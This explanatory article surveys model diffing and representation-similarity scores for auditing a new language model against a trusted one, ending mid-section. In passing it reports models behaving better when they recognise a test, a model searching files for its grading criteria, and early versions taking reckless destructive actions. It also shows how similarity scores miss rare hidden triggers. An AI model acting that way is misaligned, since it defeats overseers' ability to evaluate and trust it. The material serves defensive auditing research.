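# Comparing concepts across independently trained models to audit a new model

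## Why an auditor compares a new model with a trusted one

Model diffing finds how two AI models differ by comparing the text they produce and their internals, the long lists of numbers they compute between input and output. The models are mostly large language models, neural networks that continue a text piece by piece. Auditors use model diffing to check a new model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before people rely on it. They compare the new model (the target) with one that researchers have already studied and have some reason to trust (the reference), and focus on the differences.

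### The auditor's problem

Most safety testing treats a model as a black box. Testers write prompts and grade the responses. This works only for behaviour somebody thought to test for, and it can miss even that, because a model can respond differently to a prompt that looks like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with that model in 2025, gives an example. Anthropic ran the model on 100 artificial scenarios with an opening for misconduct, such as a chance to delete incriminating files. The model misbehaved in none of them, but over 80% of the time its response remarked that the situation looked like a test. The researchers then suppressed directions inside the model that seemed to represent "this is a test" or "this is fiction". Suppressing some of these raised the rate of misconduct, to 8–9% at most, while suppressing random directions of the same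 size left it at zero. The perfect score therefore depended partly on the scenarios looking like tests, although even the highest rate was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%.

The opposite approach is to open the model up and read everything, which is slow. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, broke down the middle-layer activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, before and after fine-tuning, into a million features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable property of the text. A person who spent a minute on each feature would need about eight working years, and that is for a single layer. Only four to five thousand features per version belonged to that version alone. At the same pace, that is about two weeks of reading. (A minute is optimistic, since most of the version-specific features had no obvious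 meaning.)

Programmers reduce their work in the same way. After an update, they rarely reread the whole program and instead review a diff, the list of lines added or removed. This makes sense only if somebody reviewed the old version. Otherwise, finding no problems in the diff means only that the new program is about as bad as the old one, and the same is true of models.

### Where the idea came from

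Lindsey and colleagues trace the problem of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team, the interpretability group around Chris Olah, which framed it in 2018. Olah pitched it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. That November, the term reached a wider public through *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's account of conversations with Olah. Hubinger describes model diffing as a systematic comparison of models at the level of concepts, and suggests using it to follow one model through its training. He reports Olah's complaint that interpretability researchers should not have to "get lucky" to find a problem. The Clarity team measured its progress with an auditing game in which one researcher tampers with an image classifier, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher then has to work out what changed using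 only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's errors.

Anthropic's interpretability team popularised the term with its 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Many researchers have since used it more narrowly, and the forum tag page *Model Diffing* records a second sense that covers only the changes fine-tuning makes to a base model.

### What there is to compare

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of often several thousand numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. For "bank" in "she sat on the river bank", the activation at an early layer might reflect little beyond the spelling, while at a middle layer it might reflect that this bank is next to water. The model's representation at a layer is the pattern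 of activations there over many inputs.

Most methods in this field assume that a model stores a recognisable property as a direction in activation space, called a feature. For instance, Anthropic found a feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is strongly active on false statements and invented terms and makes the model more likely to output words like "fake" and "fraud".

Models seem to hold many more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but three fit if they are 120 degrees apart. These three directions interfere with one another, so an activation of length 1 along one also reads as −½ (the cosine of 120 degrees) along each of the other two. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Superposition also makes it mostly useless to read single numbers from an activation,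 since each one mixes many features.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation $a$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, $f_i(a) \ge 0$ is the strength of that feature in this activation (zero for nearly all $i$), and $b$ is a constant offset. The unexplained remainder is the part of the activation that the sum does not reproduce. When Anthropic applied an SAE to the opening of a test scenario about blackmail, features for fake content, fictional entities, machine-generated text and writing about AI safety were active.

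A probe is simpler. It is a classifier that predicts one property from an activation $a$, typically by computing $w \cdot a + c$ and checking whether the result passes a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes using SAE features as probes. The researchers flagged any training transcript on which a chosen feature peaked above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A "strategic manipulation" feature flagged a transcript in which the model was searching the file system for the files containing its grading criteria.

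Unlike a probe, which only reads the activation $a$, steering changes it. While the model runs, the researcher replaces $a$ with $a + \alpha v$ for some direction $v$ and observes the effect on the output. One way to get $v$ is to take the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtract the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario." A negative $\alpha$ then pushes the model towards treating its situation as real. This was one of the interventions used to get the Sonnet 4.5 numbers above.

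### An ancestor or a stranger

Two models are easier to compare when they are related. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights and usually changes them modestly, so the coordinates of the two activation spaces largely correspond. Anthropic trained an SAE on one snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and found that its reconstruction error and sparsity held steady on other snapshots. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all the shared features pointed in nearly the same direction before and after fine-tuning. A few thousand exceptions had very low or even negative correlation. The researchers suspect, but haven't checked in depth, that the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new ways in these cases.

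This correspondence allows convenient methods. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take an SAE dictionary from before fine-tuning and fine-tune it too, to see how its features change. The changes from fine-tuning should also be easier to understand than a whole model, according to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, because fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training and is more targeted.

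Nothing of the sort holds for models trained independently, from separate random starting weights. Suppose one part of a network produces an activation $h$ and the next part multiplies it by a matrix $W$. Take any invertible matrix $R$. A network that produces $Rh$ instead, and multiplies it by $WR^{-1}$, computes the same thing:

$$(WR^{-1})(Rh) = Wh$$

Training does little to favor one of these networks over the other, although the nonlinear steps remove some of the freedom. So the 500th number in one model's activation may be unrelated to the 500th in another's, and the two lists may differ in length. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) imitates a change of architecture in a synthetic test by applying a random affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift) to one model's concept vectors. An auditor has to estimate such a transformation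 before interpreting any mismatch between the models. This makes sense only if both models hold roughly the same concepts, for which there is decent but incomplete evidence.

Comparing a new model with an ancestor is much easier, but there may be no studied ancestor to use, because new releases often have new architectures, as Jiralerspong and Bricken point out. More seriously, the comparison can't reveal traits the two models share. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless, destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic found that some of these behaviours had grown during post-training (the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), but many were already present in the base model. Comparing the finished model with its own base could easily miss those.

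### What developers do now

Anthropic's use of diffing in release audits has so far been of the ancestral kind. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer, ran both snapshots on the same sets of prompts, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \operatorname{mean}_t f_i(a_t^{\text{final}}) - \operatorname{mean}_t f_i(a_t^{\text{early}})$$

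where $t$ runs over token positions. On the tests for misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content came out among the ten largest increases. On one set the researchers measured only the prompts and left out the responses, so the model's own remarks about being in a test cannot explain the rise. Ordinary web-style documents, which served as a control, showed minimal change. This ranking is where four of the directions in the suppression experiment came from, so the diff did lead somewhere.

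A single SAE can describe changes only with features already in its dictionary, so a concept new to the final model would end up partly in the reconstruction error. That error is stable, which is some reassurance, though an average can hide a rare feature. Anthropic found no increase in features for deception or secrecy, but describes the experiments as far from airtight.

Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.5 also has a section on unsupervised model diffing, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 again compares post-training checkpoints of a single model. The changes in Opus 4.6 mostly matched the intended training (for example, features for factual accuracy were more active on honesty tests), and the researchers saw nothing particularly concerning. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no section on diffing, and its white-box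 analysis relies instead on a network that translates single activations into plain-language descriptions. All the comparisons of internals that Anthropic presents as diffing in these cards are within one model's training. Comparisons across independently trained models still appear only in research papers. Jiralerspong and Bricken's paper is the first to make them with crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two or more models at once.

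Anthropic did compare Sonnet 4.5 with a separate earlier release, Claude Sonnet 4, but only at the output. The researchers took the score that each model gives to every possible next token, exaggerated the difference, and sampled text from the result:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{target} + \alpha\,(\text{target} - \text{previous})$$

With $\alpha$ above zero, remarks about being tested became more frequent and often came earlier. Other methods need only the finished text. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, AI agents question two models and report consistent differences, such as which algorithm Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro each use by default to compute Fibonacci numbers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that, among methods limited to outputs, an improved method based on a language model did about as well overall as one built on SAEs.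 All of these methods take few resources, so an auditor should probably try them first. They cannot detect behaviour that no prompt happens to bring out, and comparing internals has to find such behaviour to justify the extra effort.

### Pairing the activations

To compare the models' internals, the auditor runs the same text through both and records pairs of activations that should correspond. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million such pairs for each comparison, half from general web text and half from chat logs. A sample of only web pages would miss differences that appear only in conversation.

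The auditor also has to choose which layers to compare. Two snapshots of one model have the same layers, so layer 20 can be compared with layer 20. For unrelated models, auditors usually choose the middle layer of each, more by convention than because of evidence, though Anthropic's SAE for Mythos Preview is about two thirds of the way up. Lindsey and colleagues took ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size and grouped the layers by the features they shared. The early layers of all three models grouped together, as did the late layers. The middle layers split, with those of the smallest model in one group and those of the two larger models in another. So the middle, where auditors tend to look, may be where models of different sizes correspond least, although this is one preliminary result. An auditor who is unsure which layer to use can include several from each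 model.

The auditor also has to match positions within the text, because models from different developers usually cut text into different tokens. Suppose one model splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and another into "unbeliev" and "able". Pairing tokens by order would leave the first model's third token without a partner. One workable rule is to pair tokens that end at the same character, so "believ" goes with "unbeliev", "able" goes with "able", and "un" is left unpaired. At a shared end point, two models that read from left to right have processed the same text, so their activations have a fair chance of representing the same thing. Jiralerspong and Bricken use their own procedure, which they call semantic window expansion.

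Chat formatting also complicates the comparison, because each developer marks the start of a user's turn differently. Even between two snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, the largest changes on random chat questions were mostly in features for formatting, such as the colon after "Human". An auditor should expect more of these changes when comparing models from different developers, and can exclude the positions of formatting tokens or learn to ignore them.

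### The procedure in five steps

The methods for independently trained models differ a great deal in their mathematics, but an audit with any of them goes roughly like this.

1. Choose a reference. It should be a model that people have examined for the problem in question, and preferably one that did not inherit the problem from the same source as the target.
2. Pair activations, by running the same varied text through both models and matching layers and positions.
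3. Align the two spaces. The auditor can fit a map $T$ that makes $T(a^{\text{target}})$ as close as possible to $a^{\text{reference}}$ over the pairs, or train a crosscoder on both models. A check on text that played no part in the fitting is essential, because a bad alignment makes everything look new.
4. List the differences: features of the target with no good counterpart in the reference, or with a very different level of activity. A missing counterpart does not show that the reference lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and no linear equivalent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they caution that Llama may well represent the concept in some other way.
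5. Test the candidates causally. The auditor steers the target along each suspicious direction, in both senses, and compares the effect with that of random directions of the same size. Most candidates will lead nowhere. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features their method marked as exclusive to one model captured no meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen, with steering and outside evaluations to follow.

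## Scores for how similar two representations are

The quickest way to compare two models is to reduce the comparison to one number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), describes more than 50 measures, some for internals and some for outputs. An auditor can run the target and the reference on the same text and compute a score for their internals, but a high score doesn't rule out a small hidden feature because of how the scores are calculated.

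### What a score has to ignore

Suppose the auditor runs $N$ inputs through both models and records the activations from one layer of each. The target's activations form a matrix $A$ and the reference's form a matrix $B$, with one row per input. Subtracting $B$ from $A$ doesn't measure how similar the representations are, because the coordinates of independently trained models don't correspond. For example, the two models may compute the same thing even if $B = -A$.

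Whoever designs a similarity score must first decide which differences between representations to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues list the common choices: reordering the coordinates, rotating or reflecting them, multiplying everything by one constant, adding a constant vector, and applying any invertible linear map. The last is controversial. One argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. But when a layer has more dimensions than there are inputs, some invertible map will carry almost any set of activations exactly onto any other, so a score that ignores these maps gives almost every pair of models a perfect score. Stretching a representation also affects training, because learning differs between directions with large activations and directions with small ones.

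Most researchers therefore ignore rotation and overall scale. A rotation preserves every distance and angle between inputs, so they compare only the shape of the cloud of points. Ignoring rotation is also a choice, because individual axes can have meaning. If someone has built word representations in which one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", a rotation destroys the meaning of that axis. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) describes the central difficulty as deciding which properties of a representation are arbitrary and which are fundamental.

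### Four scores

In the formulas below, the auditor has already subtracted the mean from each column of $A$ and $B$, which removes constant shifts.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** looks for a weighted sum of $A$'s columns and a weighted sum of $B$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on:

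$$\rho_i = \max_{u_i, v_i} \operatorname{corr}(A u_i,\, B v_i), \qquad \text{CCA}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i$$

where $m$ is the smaller of the two widths. CCA ignores every invertible linear map, so stretching one direction a thousandfold changes nothing, and a direction full of noise counts as much as the most important one. Two variants try to fix this. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of $A$. Singular-value CCA (SVCCA) first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough of them to explain 99% of the total.

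**Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA)** avoids matching coordinates at all. The matrix $AA^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs' activations, so it records which inputs the model treats as alike. CKA measures how well this matrix agrees with the same matrix for $B$:

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\langle AA^\top, BB^\top\rangle}{\|AA^\top\|_F\,\|BB^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|A^\top B\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F}$$

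Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Applying a rotation $R$ doesn't change the score because $(AR)(AR)^\top = ARR^\top A^\top = AA^\top$, and neither does rescaling, because the overall scale cancels in the fraction. Other versions replace the dot product with a function that emphasises close neighbours, such as the Gaussian (RBF) kernel.

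**Procrustes distance** takes the most literal approach. Rotate one cloud of points onto the other as well as possible, and measure what is left over:

$$d^2(A,B) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|AQ - B\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\|A^\top B\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the widths differ, the auditor can pad the narrower matrix with zeros. Procrustes distance ignores rotations and reflections but not scale, so researchers often divide each matrix by its own norm first. The squared distance then lies between 0 (identical up to rotation and scale) and 2.

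**Nearest-neighbour overlap** keeps only the local arrangement. For each input $i$, find the $k$ inputs with the closest activations in each model, $\mathcal{N}_A(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}_B(i)$, and count how many appear in both:

$$\text{overlap}_k(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal{N}_A(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_B(i)|}{k}$$

This form is usually called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. The survey also gives Jaccard similarity, which divides by the size of the two sets' union instead. If the models share five neighbours out of ten, the first version gives 0.5 and the second gives 1/3, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable. Neither score changes if a representation is rotated, rescaled, or distorted in a way that keeps each input's nearest neighbours the same.

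### A missing flag

In a simple example, models A and B process the same four inputs, two about medicine and two about sport. One input on each topic contains a codeword. Model A has two coordinates. The first represents the topic, with values $10\cdot(1,1,-1,-1)$ over the four inputs, and the second flags the codeword, with values $(1,-1,1,-1)$. Model B has only the topic coordinate. A probe can detect the codeword from model A's activations without error, but no probe can do so from model B's, because the first two inputs have identical activations there and only one of them contains the codeword.

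For linear CKA, $A^\top B$ has the entries 400 and 0, $A^\top A$ has 400 and 4 on its diagonal, and $B^\top B$ is 400:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{400^2}{\sqrt{400^2+4^2}\times 400} \approx \frac{160000}{400.02\times 400} \approx 0.99995$$

The other scores do little better:

| Score | What it ignores, besides constant shifts | Value here | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | All invertible linear maps | 1 | 1 |
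| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall scale | 0.99995 | 1 |
| Procrustes, normalised and squared | Rotation, overall scale | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | Rotation, overall scale, everything beyond the nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 |

(Neighbour overlap computed with cosine similarity, the usual choice, can change under a constant shift, but the auditor has already centred the data.)

CCA gives a perfect score because it averages over the smaller width, which is 1. Dividing by the larger width would give 0.5 and reveal the difference here, but in a layer with thousands of dimensions, one missing direction would barely change the average. SVCCA is worse because its usual cut-off keeps only enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. The topic alone explains 400/404 of model A's variance, just over 99%, so the flag is removed before the comparison starts.

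A small coordinate can greatly affect neighbour overlap when the large coordinates tie. Suppose each of the four inputs has a twin with the same topic and flag. In model A, every input's nearest neighbour is its twin. In model B, each input has three others tied for nearest, and choosing among them at random picks the twin a third of the time. The overlap therefore falls from 1 to about a third, while CKA stays at 0.99995. Real models have thousands of other features to break such ties, so a drop this large is unlikely in practice.

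CKA does badly here because it squares the variances. If the flag has $r$ times the variance of the topic, the score is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, so with $r = 0.01$ the score is only 0.00005 below 1. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the general rule that replacing one component of a representation with noise lowers CKA in proportion to the square of that component's variance. A score closely related to Procrustes distance falls in proportion to the variance itself.

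An auditor's situation is usually worse than the example, because a hidden feature may be rare as well as small. Suppose the flag is as large as the topic, with a value of 10, but switches on for only one input in 10,000. Its variance is then about a ten-thousandth of the topic's, and CKA is about five billionths below 1. If the trigger never appears in the auditor's sample, CKA is exactly 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) formally makes the same point, that a CKA score is evidence only about the activations in the sample unless the inputs are rich enough to determine the representation over the whole task.

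CKA can also be low when two models have the same features. Suppose both have 100 equally strong, uncorrelated features, but one stores 100 copies of the first. Every probe that works on one model works on the other, yet CKA is about 0.2. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplication alone can push the score all the way towards zero. A CKA score, whether low or high, therefore can't prove that a model has a foreign concept or that two models have the same concepts.

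Cloos and colleagues used recordings from monkeys' brains to test how much a high score guarantees. They started from random noise and gradually adjusted it to raise its similarity to the recordings. As they did so, they checked how well a simple classifier could identify the experimental condition from the synthetic data, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or to motion. On one of the five datasets, CKA came close to 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real recordings. They also found no threshold for a "good" score that held across datasets. On a scale that converts Procrustes distance to an angle and sets a perfect match to 1, a score of 0.5 might be good enough for one dataset, while another needed more than 0.8. The missing flag scores about 0.94 on that scale.

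### Testing the scores against behaviour

By 2021, popular scores gave conflicting results on basic questions, including whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed resolving such conflicts by experiment. A good score should be sensitive, meaning it responds to changes that affect what a model can do, and specific, meaning it does not respond to other changes.

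The first experiments used BERT, a language model from Google. The specificity test compared the layers of two copies trained from different random seeds. PWCCA failed because it put the two copies' seventh layers further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. CKA did well, and Procrustes distance could distinguish layers that were at least four or five layers apart.

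To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer (the directions along which activations vary, ranked by variance), starting with the smallest. A probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative began at 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a change as detectable once the similarity score differed by more than a new random seed would cause. CKA reached that point only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen to 63%. Procrustes distance reached it with about 85% deleted and the probe at 70% accuracy, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and the probe at 75%.

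These tests rest on intuitions about what ought to matter, and Ding and colleagues went on to a more careful version. They collected sets of models or layers, picked the most accurate one as a reference, and asked whether those further from it according to the score were also further from it in accuracy. The rank correlations (Spearman's, where 1 is perfect agreement) for the language models included these:

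| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences where shared words mislead | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

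Procrustes distance, a classical method that earlier papers had mostly overlooked, was rarely the best on an individual test but was always close to the best. It averaged 0.58 over all the language tests, slightly ahead of CKA at 0.56 and PWCCA at 0.54.

The third row is the encouraging one for an auditor, because activations from ordinary sentences carried some information about how the models would handle trick sentences outside the sample. But the models differed hugely on the trick sentences, with accuracy ranging from zero to nearly 60%. Every score failed on the last two tests, where the models differed less. Ding and colleagues offered those two tests as a challenge for future methods.

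*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison, covering 24 measures, six tests and 14 architectures for language, images and graphs. No measure did best in every case. Linear CKA ranked first overall for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

One of the six tests comes fairly close to an audit. The researchers added artificial cues for the correct label to the training data. The cue was always right for one group of models, random for another, and right on a fixed share of the examples for the rest. A good score should rate models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. On an image classifier, CKA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap all separated the groups perfectly, with a grade of 1.00. On BERT, the same three got 0.38, 0.43 and 0.64. These models had learned to rely on the cue to different degrees, and the test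 inputs also contained cues, so the difference should have been much easier to find than a rare trigger. CKA was the best all-round score for language, so its low grade here is a bad sign for using it to look for hidden cues.

A more recent method, from Khandait and Gerken's *From Layers to Networks* (2026), compares several layers at once. It converts each layer's matrix of similarities between inputs into the transition probabilities of a random walk over the inputs, multiplies the resulting matrices together, and applies CKA to the product. On Ding and colleagues' antonym test, this raised the rank correlation from 0.23 for ordinary CKA to 0.41, and on the numbers test from 0.12 to 0.20. On *ReSi*'s tests with SmolLM2, a small modern language model, a variant that uses distances instead of dot products scored 0.74 for agreement with differences in output, compared with 0.52 for CKA.

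This is progress, but the best layers to compare depended on the question. Layers spread through the network worked best for predicting differences in accuracy, and the deepest layers for differences in individual outputs. An auditor who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is can't choose layers this way. The models in these *ReSi* comparisons also differed only in their training seeds, so the results give little evidence about models from different developers.

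### Why internals and behaviour come apart

Even a perfect similarity score for two models' representations would not establish that the models behave the same way. Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. But two models can give the same outputs with different representations. Models that agree on easy inputs may also disagree on unusual ones.

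*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies networks with no nonlinear steps, where the point is easiest to see. A two-layer network of this kind computes $W_2W_1x$. As before, $W_2$ can cancel a change in $W_1$. But if only $W_2$ changes, the hidden activations stay identical while the output differs. In the paper's simulations, how well linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended mainly on the type of solution each network had found, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

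*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports a more hopeful result using its own similarity measure. As the similarity of two representations approached 1, so did the probability that they supported nearly the same accuracy, defined as an accuracy ratio above 0.95. Dissimilar representations often supported similar accuracy too. A model that misbehaves on one input in 10,000 would easily meet the 0.95 threshold, so the result is much less useful for finding a backdoor than for choosing between two image classifiers.

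### Using a score in an audit

Scores are still useful for coarse questions, such as which layer of the target to compare with which layer of the reference. The auditor can score every pair of layers and pick the best matches. *ReSi* provides decent evidence for this use. In its test on BERT, CKA fell almost without exception as the distance between layers grew (a rank correlation of 0.96), although those layers all belonged to one model. CKA has also been used in reconstructing planted triggers.

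CKA scores depend on the number of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA stabilised at about 10,000 images, while one that emphasised close neighbours needed 30,000. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that CKA can report similarity that isn't there when there are too few inputs for the number of dimensions, so wide models can look more alike than they are. Even a stable score can miss differences on rare inputs. A trigger that occurs once in 10,000 inputs appears about once in a sample of 10,000, and the score will be just as stable without it.

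*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) points out that most of these methods measure how similar two models are without showing what makes them similar or different. Neighbour overlap partly avoids this problem because it is an average of separate values for each input. Instead of averaging, the auditor can sort the inputs by their own overlap, lowest first. If a prompt's nearest neighbours in the reference model are other prompts about cooking, but in the target model they are unrelated prompts that contain the same odd phrase, the phrase is worth a closer look. This only works if the sample contains several prompts with the phrase, so an auditor who already suspects a particular phrase should add some prompts that contain it.

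## How far independently trained models converge

An auditor can learn something from a mismatch between two models only if the models match in most other respects. The main studies since 2024 all find some overlap in which inputs independently trained models treat as similar. Researchers still dispute whether the models have more in common than that.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training objective, data and type of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and a model that learns enough about either should come to represent the same world that produced them.

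"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 image models by nearest-neighbour overlap. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than models that did badly. The paper then compared image models with language models. The image models were given pictures from Wikipedia and the language models were given the captions, to test whether pictures that were neighbours in one model had captions that were neighbours in the other. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the image models, although most of these models had trained on only one kind of data.

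The highest agreement score was about 0.16 out of 1. At that score, the models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours compared for each input in a set of 1,024 picture–caption pairs, while chance would give 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall from 1 is noise or a real difference.

They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. They also proved convergence in an idealised case. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of events that happen close together from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, the best representation $f$ satisfies

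$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions. An image model and a language model would then end up with the same dot products, and therefore the same distances between events.

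Real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. For example, a photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." More detailed captions raised agreement in Huh and colleagues' own test, as one would expect if missing information were part of the problem. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend with capability continues in newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative. It also found that agreement between image and language models is well below agreement between models of the same type, which is encouraging for an auditor who compares two language models. The caption results also suggest using prompts with plenty of content, because a vague five-word prompt gives two models little to agree about.

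Size may matter less than the original results suggested. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 109 million parameters, trained on the text accompanying 940 million web images, scored 0.184 with image models. Qwen2.5-72B, which is several hundred times larger, scored 0.154. So the largest available model isn't necessarily the best reference for an audit.

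Huh and colleagues limit their argument for convergence to models that have to do many things well, because a narrow system may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. A planted trigger is this kind of shortcut, since nothing about the world makes an arbitrary phrase a signal to misbehave. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect the trigger in a reference model, and an auditor would hope not to find it there.

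### When one model's concepts must exist in another

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make identical predictions with entirely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when this can't happen in *Natural Latents*. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who see the same series of numbers. Alice treats them as rolls of one biased die, and Bob models them with a big neural network. They agree on the odds of any bet. The question is whether anything in Bob's network has to correspond to the bias of Alice's die.

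Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of what both agents observe, such as the first 500 rolls and the next 500. Each agent explains them with a latent, a variable that the agent doesn't observe directly: $\Lambda^A$ for Alice and $\Lambda^B$ for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell use these conditions:

- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent accounts for everything that connects the two parts. Once the latent is known, $X_1$ carries no further information about $X_2$.
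- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda^A$.

If the first two conditions hold, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if redundancy also holds. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. The die's bias comes close, because either batch of 500 rolls gives a good estimate of it and the batches are independent given the bias.

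Redundancy is sufficient for Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ to be a function of Bob's, because if both parts reveal $\Lambda^A$, it is information they share, and Bob's latent must capture all shared information. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, and Alice's latent is a function of each only if each part reveals it.

The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then

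$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where the left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who knows Bob's. In one worked example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000. The second batch reveals which side came up more often in the first, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left. Mediation is exact here, so the coin's bias must determine that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

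There is no evidence yet that real language models meet these conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are gases, dice and coins, and they measured no trained network. Two language models never give exactly the same probabilities, and it isn't clear which of their activations should count as the latent. Critics quoted in *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* doubted that this line of research had come much closer to major empirical tests in two years. *The plan 2025 update* still treats how a network represents the structure of its environment as a core question. Even where the conditions hold, the function from Bob's latent to Alice's can be arbitrarily complicated, but most auditing tools look for a linear map.

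Still, redundancy gives a rough idea of which concepts should match. Either half of a long document usually reveals its language, topic and tone, so two good models should both represent these. If a trigger phrase occurs only once, the half without it reveals nothing about it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a reference model has a matching concept. The reference model may still have one, since any model that can read may represent the phrase. Long prompts are therefore a sensible way to check that two models' ordinary concepts match.

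### Subtracting chance

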